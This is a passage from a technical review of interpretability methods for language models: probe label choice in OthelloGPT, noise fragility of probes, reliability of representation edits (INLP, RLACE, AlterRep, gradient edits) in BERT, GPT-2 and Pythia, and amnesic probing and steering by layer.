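The best-known case in which the choice of labels changed the conclusion involves Othello, a board game for two players. They take turns placing black or white discs on 64 squares, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT on lists of legal moves, only to predict a legal next move. The training data did not show the board.

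The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. MLP probes recovered the board with high accuracy but linear probes did poorly, so the model seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same eight-layer model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. These are some of the accuracies they give for eight successive points in the model:

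| Labels | Probe | 2nd point | 3rd point | 5th point | 7th point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 74.8% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Black, white, empty | MLP | 88.6% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 94.8% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

At the seventh point, the linear separability gap for colour is 23.9 percentage points. For the new labels, it can't be more than 0.4 percentage points because the linear probe is already 99.6% accurate.

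The reason is again an exclusive-or, this time between whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. A disc is black when $m \times p = +1$ and white when $m \times p = -1$. A vector may contain both $m$ and $p$ in linear form, but a linear probe can't multiply them. An MLP probe gets the colour right by computing the product itself, which the model may never do.

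This also roughly explains why the linear probe for colour levels off near 75%. On average over a full game, about 54% of squares have a disc. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time.

Researchers who change the labels until a linear probe succeeds could find whatever they hope to find. In this case, the rules of Othello justified the new labels in advance. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that a player needs to know only which discs are their own to find the legal moves. That paper found nearly identical accuracies, and its linear probe worked even on a model with one layer. Nanda and colleagues also edited the vectors along the probe's directions, and the model's predicted moves then matched the altered board almost perfectly. Later work, such as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based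 Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), builds on the finding that the model represents the board linearly.

The control using an untrained copy of the model is less convincing. A linear probe on that copy scored 34% to 37%, while guessing each square's most likely state at each move scores 61.8%. A reasonably fitted probe should at least come close to that score, so comparing against the untrained copy probably makes the trained model look better than it should.

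In language models too, a large gap between MLP and linear probes may depend on how the researcher defined the property. This could happen with subject number, as in the earlier example of a vector that stores two nouns' numbers and a flag for which noun is the subject.

### When accuracy stops changing

Accuracy can't distinguish between layers that all score close to 100%, as with the flat inflection curves in BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found the same problem when comparing checkpoints from training. The study used linear probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open 16-layer model, to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones in pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Mean accuracy across layers reached about 94% by training step 4,000 and barely changed over the next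 32,000 steps.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much noise it takes to break each probe:

1. Train a linear probe on a layer's vectors as usual.
2. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the test vectors.
3. Score the same probe on the noisy vectors without retraining it.
4. Repeat with larger values of $\sigma$, from 0.1 up to 100.
5. Record the smallest $\sigma$ at which accuracy falls below 60%. If accuracy never falls that far, record the largest value tried.

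In symbols, the critical noise at layer $\ell$ is

$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma \in \mathcal{S} : A(f_\ell,\, h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $f_\ell$ is the probe, $A$ is its accuracy and $\mathcal{S}$ is the list of noise levels. A low value means that the probe is fragile. This can happen because the two kinds of sentence lie close to the boundary, or because the difference between them depends on only a few directions.

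The first results seemed to reveal a good deal that accuracy had hidden:

| Training step | Mean accuracy | Critical noise, early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.2% | 8.6 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 3.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 |
| 36,000 | 95.3% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Scale explained most of why late layers appeared far more robust to noise than early ones, and why every part of the model appeared to grow more fragile late in training. The typical size of an entry grew from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones, so noise of 0.3 is more than twice the size of a typical early entry but less than a third of a typical late one.

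Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's vectors to the same typical size, retrained the probes and repeated the test. After rescaling, late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise as early ones, down from almost 15 times as much at step 10,000 and 7 times at step 36,000. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 on the original scale but rose from 13.8 to 15.0 after rescaling. Even the remaining factor of two may not be a real difference in robustness, because layers also differ in how their variance is spread across directions.

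The measure did better at comparing models at the same layer. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early checkpoint on three kinds of text: moral tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and non-moral prose by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in each case, but the model trained on repeated statements was the most fragile. It was still the most fragile after a correction for scale, with a critical noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. But the correction removed about two thirds of the difference, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the model trained on moral tales ran from 0.01 to 0.91. This is weak support for a general claim, especially with only one fine-tuning run per text.

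In the same study, a classifier that used only the words in each sentence, with no language model, separated the moral pairs with 86% accuracy. High probe accuracy on these pairs may therefore reflect word choice alone. To address this, the study used harder pairs, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, in which the moral difference depends on the rest of the sentence. It trained probes on three types of pair and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. In the final model, the probes reached 84.8% accuracy and the word-based classifier reached 59.8%. When probe accuracy is near its ceiling, a harder test of this kind may reveal more than adding noise does.

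### Checks before interpreting a layer curve

For a property such as subject number in GPT-2, these experiments suggest the following checks:

1. Train the same probes at every layer of an untrained copy of the model and plot both curves. Any rise or fall that the two curves share may come from the architecture.
2. Choose control labels that preserve the most likely shortcut, whether that is the word, its position or the nearest noun. Plot accuracy on the real and control labels separately, because selectivity can rise just because control accuracy falls.
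3. Repeat the probes with several random seeds and amounts of training data, or calculate description length. If two layers change places between seeds, treat them as tied.
4. Report accuracy separately for examples in which correlated properties disagree, such as "the boy with the keys".
5. Before calling a property nonlinear, tune the linear and MLP probes equally hard and try other labels that fit the model's task.
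6. If every layer is close to 100%, test the probes on new kinds of sentence. If the test uses noise, scale the noise to the size of each layer's vectors.

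## Whether edits to a layer do what they are meant to do

Even a probe that passes these checks can't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads, so researchers test this by editing the vector. Suppose they edit BERT's vector at the blank in "the boy with the keys ____ the door" so that it encodes a plural subject. If BERT then gives "lock" a higher probability than "locks", it probably uses the subject's number at that layer.

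That conclusion holds only if the edit worked as intended. If traces of the singular subject remain, BERT may still prefer "locks" even though it relies on subject number. If the edit also reverses the distractor's number, or damages the vector in general, a change in BERT's preferred verb is poor evidence that it relies on subject number. Canby and colleagues trained their validation probes to measure both kinds of failure.

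### Completeness, intervention selectivity and reliability

An edit can have one of two aims. A counterfactual intervention gives the vector a different value, such as plural instead of singular. Concept removal erases the property, so that the vector favours neither value. In both cases, Canby and colleagues give the edited vector to a validation probe and compare the resulting probabilities with those a perfect edit would produce. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap:

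$$\delta(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z) - Q(z)|.$$

Let $\hat{h}$ be the edited vector and $P_v(Z \mid \hat{h})$ the validation probe's probabilities for the target property $Z$. A perfect counterfactual edit would put all the probability on the new value $z'$, so completeness is one minus the distance from that goal. This simplifies to the probability of the new value:

$$c = 1 - \delta\big(P_v(Z \mid \hat{h}),\, \mathbb{1}[Z = z']\big) = P_v(Z = z' \mid \hat{h}).$$

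For concept removal, the goal is an equal probability for each of the $k$ possible values, written $\mathcal{U}$. The fraction in front of the distance stretches the scale so that it still runs from 0 to 1:

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta\big(P_v(Z \mid \hat{h}),\, \mathcal{U}\big).$$

Intervention selectivity uses a validation probe for a property $Z_j$ that the edit should leave alone, here the distractor's number. It compares the probabilities before and after the edit:

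$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta\big(P_v(Z_j \mid \hat{h}),\, P_v(Z_j \mid h)\big), \qquad m = \max(1 - \min P,\ \max P),$$

where $P$ stands for the probabilities before the edit and $m$ is the largest shift that was possible from there. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with control-task selectivity.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the averages, $C$ and $S$, over all test vectors:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

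Suppose an edit should make a singular subject plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, so completeness is 0.8. The probabilities for the distractor shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3. This is a distance of 0.2, and the largest possible was 0.9, so intervention selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.9 \approx 0.78$. Reliability is then $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.78 / (0.8 + 0.78) \approx 0.79$.

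If the aim had been to remove the information, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would be 0.3 away from the goal of 0.5 and 0.5, and completeness would be only $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$.

The harmonic mean prevents an edit that does nothing from scoring well. Such an edit has perfect intervention selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero, whereas the arithmetic mean would be about 0.5.

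### Deleting directions: INLP and RLACE

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, removes a property by deleting the directions that linear probes use to read it:

1. Train a linear probe for subject number on the layer's vectors, and scale its weight vector $w$ to length one.
2. Subtract each vector's component along that direction: $h \leftarrow h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
3. Train a new linear probe on what is left and delete its direction too.
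4. Stop after $r$ rounds.

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the second step gives $(0, 4)$. One round is often not enough, because a model can spread a property over several directions. Canby and colleagues tried every value of $r$ from 0 to 40.

RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) looks for all $r$ directions together. It sets a linear probe with weights $\theta$ against a projection $P$ that deletes $r$ directions:

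$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top P h_n\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the probe's loss on example $n$ with label $y_n$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss and $P$ to raise it, until even the best linear probe can predict little about the label from what remains.

Both methods target only what a linear probe can read. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, describe earlier work in which researchers used INLP to remove properties from BERT's early layers, but BERT recovered them in later ones. They think this probably happened because BERT also encodes the properties nonlinearly. INLP also makes random changes to the vectors along with the intended ones. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that two newer removal methods,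 Mean Projection and LEACE, are more targeted.

### Reversing directions: AlterRep

AlterRep is a linear counterfactual method that reuses INLP's probes. It doesn't delete a vector's component along each probe's direction but moves it to the side of the boundary that belongs to the new value:

$$\hat{h} = P_N h + \alpha\, t \sum_{i=1}^{r} |w_i \cdot h|\; w_i.$$

Here $P_N h$ is the vector INLP would produce, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and $t$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the new value. In the example above, suppose a positive first coordinate means singular and the new value is plural. With $\alpha = 1$, AlterRep turns $(3, 4)$ into $(-3, 4)$, whereas INLP gave $(0, 4)$.

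### Gradient edits guided by an MLP probe

INLP, RLACE and AlterRep edit every vector along the same few directions. A gradient edit calculates a separate direction for each vector, and it can follow the curved boundary of an MLP probe. Davies and colleagues borrowed the technique from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The steps are:

1. Train an MLP probe for subject number on the layer's vectors. This is the interventional probe.
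2. Choose a vector and calculate the probe's loss for the new value, such as "plural".
3. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each entry of the vector changed slightly. The probe's weights stay fixed.
4. Move the entries so that the loss falls, but move none of them by more than a limit, $\epsilon$.
5. Put the edited vector back into the model and run the remaining layers.

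Canby and colleagues tested three versions. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$\hat{h} = h - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_h\, \mathcal{L}(g(h), z')\big),$$

where $g$ is the interventional probe and $\mathcal{L}$ its loss for the new value $z'$. If $h = (0.3, -0.2)$, the gradient is $(-0.5, 2)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the result is $(0.4, -0.3)$. Both entries move by the same amount, although the loss is four times as sensitive to one as to the other. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps, recalculates the gradient at each one, and pulls back any entry that has moved further than $\epsilon$. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

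Gradient edits don't strictly need the limit. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, had already edited BERT's vectors in much the same way without one, stopping only when the probe's loss had not improved for 5,000 consecutive steps. Davies and colleagues added the limit to reduce damage to other properties. It still allows a sizeable edit when a vector has many entries. With $\epsilon = 0.112$ and 768 entries, FGSM moves the whole vector by $0.112 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 3.1$.

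### Results at the last layer

Stronger edits generally raise completeness and lower intervention selectivity, so every method involves a trade-off. Canby and colleagues tried many strengths, including 29 values of $\epsilon$, and reported each method at its most reliable setting. These are the results for BERT's last layer:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
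|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Gradient counterfactual | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient counterfactual | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | Gradient counterfactual | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

The removal methods leave the distractor's grammatical number largely intact but don't erase the subject's. INLP has a completeness of 0.331, which means that after it is applied, the validation probe still gives one of the two values a probability of about 0.83 on average.

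The gradient edits change the subject's number, but they also disturb the distractor's. If every edit took the distractor probe from certainty to an even split, intervention selectivity would be 0.5. The gradient methods score below 0.4, so they probably often reverse the probe's prediction for the distractor. One possible cause is that Canby and colleagues deliberately left natural correlations in the interventional probes' training data, because researchers often can't remove them in practice. An interventional probe may partly rely on the nearest noun's number, in which case an edit guided by it would also change the distractor's number.

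AlterRep's perfect completeness is less impressive than it looks, because the measure doesn't penalise edits that exaggerate the difference between singular and plural. The same validation probe is wrong in 0.6% of sentences with unedited vectors, so real vectors can't average more than about 0.997 on this scale. AlterRep's vectors are therefore more clearly singular or plural, to the probe, than the ones BERT produces.

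The results for GPT-2 and Pythia look very different. All three gradient methods have a last-layer reliability between 0.92 and 0.98 in these models, so completeness and intervention selectivity must both be at least 0.85. INLP's reliability varies even more between models. It is 0.106 on GPT-2, so either completeness or intervention selectivity must be close to zero, but 0.841 on Pythia-1.4B, slightly above AlterRep's score on BERT. The February version's abstract describes removal methods as "far less reliable" than counterfactual ones, which fits BERT and GPT-2 much better than Pythia-1.4B.

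Canby and colleagues also passed the edited last-layer vectors to BERT's prediction head to see which verb form it ranked higher. At most strengths, AlterRep made it rank the wrong form for the original sentence higher almost every time. Gradient edits had the same effect only when $\epsilon$ was above its most reliable setting, where intervention selectivity was much lower. In general, more reliable edits had larger effects on the verb, mainly because they were more complete.

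Part of that pattern follows from the methods' different aims. A perfect removal would reduce BERT's choice between the two verb forms to chance, lowering its accuracy from 98.6% to about 50%. A perfect counterfactual edit would lower it to nearly zero. Comparing removal with counterfactual methods will therefore show larger effects for the "better" edits even if both kinds work as intended. Comparing different strengths of a single method avoids this problem, and for most methods the effect still grew with reliability. RLACE was an exception, with similar effects on the verb at quite different levels of reliability.

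### Reliability by layer

In BERT, all three gradient methods are more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep is the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12. The removal methods are the least reliable at nearly every layer. FGSM and PGD give the best results overall, at layer 4. The gradient methods become less reliable in later layers because even small values of $\epsilon$ disturb the distractor's number.

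In the abstract of the BERT-only version of February 2025, Canby and colleagues concluded from this that, in general, nonlinear interventions are more reliable in early and intermediate layers, and linear ones in later layers. They explained this pattern by conjecturing that the earlier layers are less linear than the last one.

Canby and colleagues changed their conclusion after adding GPT-2 and Pythia to the study. The abstract of their December 2025 version describes nonlinear interventions as "almost always more reliable than linear interventions" and no longer mentions an advantage for linear edits in later layers. That advantage now looks specific to BERT, or to how the study measured BERT, rather than common to transformers in general.

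The earlier explanation also wrongly predicts where linear edits should have an advantage. If they did best wherever the encoding was most linear, their advantage should be at least as clear at GPT-2's last layer as at BERT's, because GPT-2 lacks the extra nonlinear step in BERT's prediction head. But the gradient methods already score at least 0.92 at GPT-2's last layer, which leaves little room for a linear method to do better.

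BERT differs from the other four models in several ways. It can attend to the words after the blank, its vector comes from a mask token, and its distractor probe is weaker. With only one model of this type in the study, we can't tell which difference matters.

### Accurate probes, unreliable edits

Reliability is of little use as a measure unless the validation probe is accurate. Suppose a probe for the distractor gave "singular" a probability of 0.8 for every vector. No edit could change its output, so every edit would have perfect intervention selectivity.

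Something similar may explain some perfect scores in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026). For tests built from the CausalGym benchmark, the paper uses the type of preposition near the verb as the property that edits should leave unchanged. Its example for pronoun gender, "John walked because", contains no preposition. If the other sentences in that test don't either, a probe can always predict "none" and be correct, which would explain why all four methods compared have an intervention selectivity of 1.000 on it.

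Accurate probes don't guarantee reliable edits. At BERT's last layer, the same two validation probes gave reliability scores from 0.43 to 0.83 depending on the editing method. The MLP interventional probe at that layer was 99.5% accurate for the subject's number, yet the gradient edits had a reliability of only 0.51 to 0.55. Probe accuracy also doesn't show which layer is best to edit. The most reliable edits are at layer 4, even though subject number is easiest to read at the last layer.

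A probe is accurate if the model's ordinary vectors fall on the correct side of its boundary. The effect of an edit also depends on the boundary's orientation, and the edit may move the vector into a region where the probe had no training examples. The probe in the earlier artificial example, which weights the subject's entry and the distractor's entry equally, classified every training example correctly. But if we push the vector $(1, 1)$ along the probe's weights until it crosses the boundary, it ends up at a point such as $(-0.1, -0.1)$, and both nouns have changed from singular to plural.

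Khorasani and colleagues show that a poor interventional probe is also a problem. They tested AlterRep, FGSM and PGD at the last layer of Pythia-70M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer next-word model. Most of their probes were more than 90% accurate, but on some tasks in Pythia-70M the interventional probe's accuracy fell to about 70%, which made all three kinds of edit unstable. They improved its accuracy by using more of the data to train the probe and less to check it.

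They also proposed a method that needs no interventional probe, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI). It uses the model's own output weights. To turn "locks" into "lock" at the last layer, it repeatedly moves the vector along the difference between the two words' weights:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(w_{\text{lock}} - w_{\text{locks}}).$$

These are the reliability scores on sentences from the same Wikipedia corpus that Canby and colleagues used:

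| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.872 | 0.892 |
| AlterRep | 0.774 | 0.488 |
| PGD | 0.469 | 0.609 |
| FGSM | 0.424 | 0.610 |

In Llama, the gradient edits did poorly even though the probes were more than 90% accurate. On another test, in which a phrase like "with the keys" separates the subject from its verb, FGSM scored 0.908 and PGD 0.365 in Llama, but PGD did better in Pythia-70M, where it scored 0.922 and FGSM 0.658. Both methods follow the gradient of an interventional probe for the same property, so how an edit uses the probe can matter as much as how accurate the probe is.

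These scores are also far below the 0.92 to 0.98 that Canby and colleagues found for gradient edits in larger Pythia models. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Khorasani and colleagues added a third distractor label for sentences without a distractor. Their lower scores still suggest that the high scores may not carry over to other models and set-ups.

HDMI's scores show that an edit can be reliable without an interventional probe. The subtraction in the formula matters, because completeness in Llama fell from 0.941 to 0.741 when the researchers raised the new verb's score without also lowering the old verb's. However, HDMI is a poor tool for finding out whether a model uses subject number to choose a verb. It moves the vector in whatever direction favours the new verb, so the verb would be expected to change whether or not the model uses subject number. The more informative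 result is that a validation probe's prediction of the subject's number usually changes too.

Probe accuracy does not predict whether an edit will affect the model's output. Tucker and colleagues compared a BERT trained to fill in blanks with one fine-tuned to answer questions. Their probes recovered sentence structure well from both. They used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling", where the blank can be "was" or "were" depending on whether the woman saw only the boy or both. In the fill-in model, editing the vectors towards the reading where she saw both raised the probability of plural verbs, most consistently in layers 6 to 14. In the question-answering model, similar edits changed the structure the probe detected but had small and inconsistent effects on the answers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*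 (2026) also found that probe accuracy alone doesn't predict whether an intervention will succeed.

Edits to the fill-in model worked when guided by a probe for the distance between words in the sentence's structure, but not when guided by a probe for each word's depth in that structure, although both probes were accurate. For distance, MLP probes guided more effective edits than the linear probe did.

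### Do reliable nonlinear edits mean nonlinear encoding?

If edits guided by an MLP probe work better than linear ones, that doesn't necessarily mean the model encodes the property nonlinearly. Canby and colleagues write that their results don't directly confirm or refute the hypothesis that models encode features linearly.

A successful gradient edit is weak evidence of whether a layer encodes grammatical number linearly or nonlinearly, because an MLP probe can also learn a flat boundary. If the model encodes number linearly, the gradient points across that boundary and the edit can work well. The last layer of GPT-2 is probably an example. The output step is linear, so the information that decides the verb must be largely linear there, yet gradient edits are highly reliable.

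The failure of a linear edit would be more informative only if the linear and nonlinear edits were otherwise the same. But AlterRep reverses components along the directions of several probes and doesn't limit the change to any entry. The gradient methods use one probe, adjust the edit to each vector and keep every entry within $\epsilon$ of its old value. Any of these differences could affect reliability.

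Davies and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which is to run the same gradient edit once with a linear probe and once with an MLP probe, and compare the effects. With two labels, the gradient of a linear probe has the same direction at every vector. The MLP probe's advantage would then come mostly from letting the direction vary, if researchers tuned both probes and the strength of both edits equally well.

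Even if the MLP probe did clearly better in that test, it wouldn't prove that the model stores subject number nonlinearly. Suppose, as earlier, that a vector stores the numbers of two nouns and a flag for which one is the subject, each in linear form. A linear edit uses the same direction for every sentence, so it can only change the subject's number by changing the distractor's too. A gradient edit guided by an MLP probe can use the flag to change mainly the subject's number. It would have higher intervention selectivity, even though every stored entry is linear and the model hasn't yet computed the subject's number.

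A researcher who wants to change subject number in the middle layers of these models will probably do better with a gradient edit than with AlterRep, whatever explains the difference.

### How far to trust the validation probes

All of these reliability scores depend on validation probes, so Canby and colleagues repeated the measurements for BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes instead of MLP ones. In BERT, the order of the methods at each layer stayed the same, and the scores of the gradient edits hardly changed. AlterRep's intervention selectivity fell, which reduced its lead in the late layers. INLP and RLACE became more complete and less selective, as the researchers had expected, because a linear edit changes the kind of information a linear probe detects.

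A more basic difficulty is that the validation probes were never trained on edited vectors. Canby and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted to learn what the existing model would extract from edited vectors, and its later layers were not trained on them either. A probe trained on edited vectors might learn to recover traces of the old value that the model itself would not detect. Earlier critics, including Kumar and colleagues, had mostly tested instead whether a model could be retrained to recover a removed property.

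Probes can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar vectors, and this affects removal most. Every subject in an English sentence is either singular or plural, so a vector with number erased is unlike any the probe was trained on. Canby and colleagues think this is why removal scores so much worse in BERT than AlterRep, which switches the number instead of erasing it, although both use the same linear probes.

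The goal for removal may also be too strict. It requires a probe that finds no trace of number to give singular and plural equal probabilities. But about 70% of the subjects in the probe's training data are singular, so such a probe may well give probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3. Completeness would then be only about 0.6, even if the removal were perfect. INLP's completeness in BERT is 0.331, well below that, so the strict goal can't fully explain its low score.

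The main worry about gradient edits is that they may change the probe's output without changing how the model uses the vector. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. Both are found by searching for a change to the input that produces a different output, and the search can't establish whether that change is meaningful.

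The earlier example in which matching signs mean a singular subject shows how this could happen. The MLP probe there relied on $|h_1+h_2|$, which was 2 for singular subjects and 0 for plural ones, so a threshold of 1 separates them perfectly. Applying FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.6$ to the singular vector $(1, 1)$ lowers both entries to 0.4. Their sum drops to 0.8, so the probe predicts "plural". But the signs still match, so a model that relies on the signs would still treat the subject as singular. A second MLP probe, trained on other sentences, could easily learn the same threshold and make the same mistake, in which case completeness would be high even though the edit had failed.

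Training the validation probe on separate data is therefore only partial protection. Linear validation probes help more because they are less likely to share an MLP probe's quirks. The model's own output is stronger evidence still, and Tucker and colleagues use it to answer the objection. They took sentences with two valid readings and looked for edits that changed both the probe's output and the model's word choice in the expected direction. Gradient edits at BERT's last layer can also switch the verb, but mostly at strengths that do considerable damage to the distractor's number.

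A direct test would compare the edited vector for "the boy with the keys" with the vector the model produces for "the boys with the keys". If the edit made the subject plural, the two should be similar in the ways that affect later layers. Such pairs would be easy to make for subject number, but Canby and colleagues designed their framework to work without them so that researchers can use it for properties where pairs are hard to construct.

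BERT's intervention selectivity is probably the weakest measurement in the study, because it depends on a distractor probe that beats the majority baseline by only about seven points at the last layer. A weak probe can distort the result in either direction. Edits will look harmless if the probe's output barely depends on the vector, but if it relies on faint or accidental cues, almost any edit will change its prediction, even one that leaves the distractor's number intact.

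The comparison between AlterRep and the gradient methods depends heavily on BERT's distractor probe. If FGSM had the same intervention selectivity as AlterRep at BERT's last layer, its reliability would rise from 0.55 to 0.79, closing about 86% of the gap with AlterRep. At Pythia-160M's last layer, where the distractor probe is more accurate, gradient edits score at least 0.92. BERT's vectors may be harder to edit without side effects, or the weaker probe may exaggerate the side effects. Training a better distractor probe for BERT, on more sentences that contain a distractor, would help tell these explanations apart.

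## Whether the most accurate layer is the one the model uses

Many researchers who edit a layer to change a model's output choose the layer where a probe is most accurate. They assume that the model relies on a property at the layer where that property is easiest to read, or at least that an edit there will have the most effect. In some models, the probe is most accurate at the same layer where edits have the most effect, but in others the two layers are ten apart.

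### Removing properties from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared probe accuracy with importance for six properties in the smaller BERT. For each property, they ran INLP on the last layer's vectors until a new linear probe did little better than the majority baseline. They then passed the edited vectors to BERT's prediction head and counted the property as important if BERT got many more words wrong. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

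In the first version of the experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94%:

| Property | Directions deleted, of 768 | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
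| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes on BERT's last layer found phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet deleting this information made BERT's word predictions very slightly better. The prediction head therefore doesn't need it, though Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it.

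They also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance across the six properties (rank correlation about 0.09 in absolute value, p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than the result for phrase boundaries because it depends heavily on how accuracy and importance are measured. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy largely because 86% of words have the same label. If we instead measure how much of the gap between the baseline and 100% each probe closes, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy becomes 0.60. If we keep raw accuracy but subtract the damage done by random deletion from that loss, it becomes 0.58. With only six properties, neither figure is statistically significant, so we can't tell from this study whether accuracy tracks importance in general.

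To compare layers, Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from one layer of BERT at a time and ran the rest of the model unchanged. When the word was masked, deleting part of speech (12 labels) did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the model. When the word was visible, probes scored above 80% at every layer, but deletion did by far the most damage at layer 11, 41 points more than random deletion did. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* had placed part of speech in the early layers, using a larger BERT and visible words.

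BERT could also partly rebuild the deleted information. When the input words were visible, deleting part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when it was deleted from a layer in the second half. A small effect from an early deletion may therefore mean that BERT recovered the information, not that it didn't use it.

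### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied the same method to subject number, using sentences from the Wikipedia corpus that Canby and colleagues later used. In "the boy with the keys ____ the door", they would probe and edit two positions, the subject "boy" and the blank:

| Position | Where a linear probe reads number | Where deleting number harms the choice of verb |
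|---|---|---|
| The subject | Every layer, almost perfectly | Up to layer 8 |
| The blank | Not at the embedding, then rising to almost perfect by about layer 7 | After layer 9 |

In the last few layers, a linear probe can still read the grammatical number of "boy" from its vector almost perfectly, but BERT no longer needs that information there. An accuracy curve for that position would be high and flat, so it wouldn't show the change.

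A probe can easily read the subject's grammatical number at the blank a few layers before deleting it there starts to affect BERT's prediction. This is probably because BERT can replace the deleted information by attending to the other words again. The copy at the blank becomes essential only after the subject's number has stopped flowing there.

Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention to see how the subject's grammatical number reaches the blank. Blocking it in any single layer had almost no effect. Stopping the blank from attending directly to the subject over layers 6 to 10 lowered accuracy on the verb by about 10 points. Stopping every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to about 40 points, with the largest effect over layers 2 to 8. Much of the information therefore reaches the blank through other words, where probes at the subject and the blank would miss it.

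Deleting grammatical number reduced both how much of it later linear probes could read and how often BERT chose the right verb, and the two drops were close in size. Lasri and colleagues take this as strong evidence that BERT uses a linear encoding of number to choose the verb.

### Steering and probing in newer models

Deleting information at a layer shows whether the model depends on it there. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the vectors to change the model's output, shows where an edit works. If the model has another source for the same information, deleting it at one layer may have little effect even though steering works well there.

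Several studies from 2026 measured steering layer by layer, but none covers BERT, GPT-2 or Pythia. Most of the models they tested differ from those three in what they take as input or how they produce text, so the layer numbers shouldn't be carried over.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three "omni-modal" models, which accept text, audio and images. They steered each layer separately towards joy, anger or sadness, and an outside classifier scored the emotion of the text that the model wrote. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last:

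| Model | Layers | Most accurate layer | Its depth | Best layer for steering | Its depth | Correlation of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
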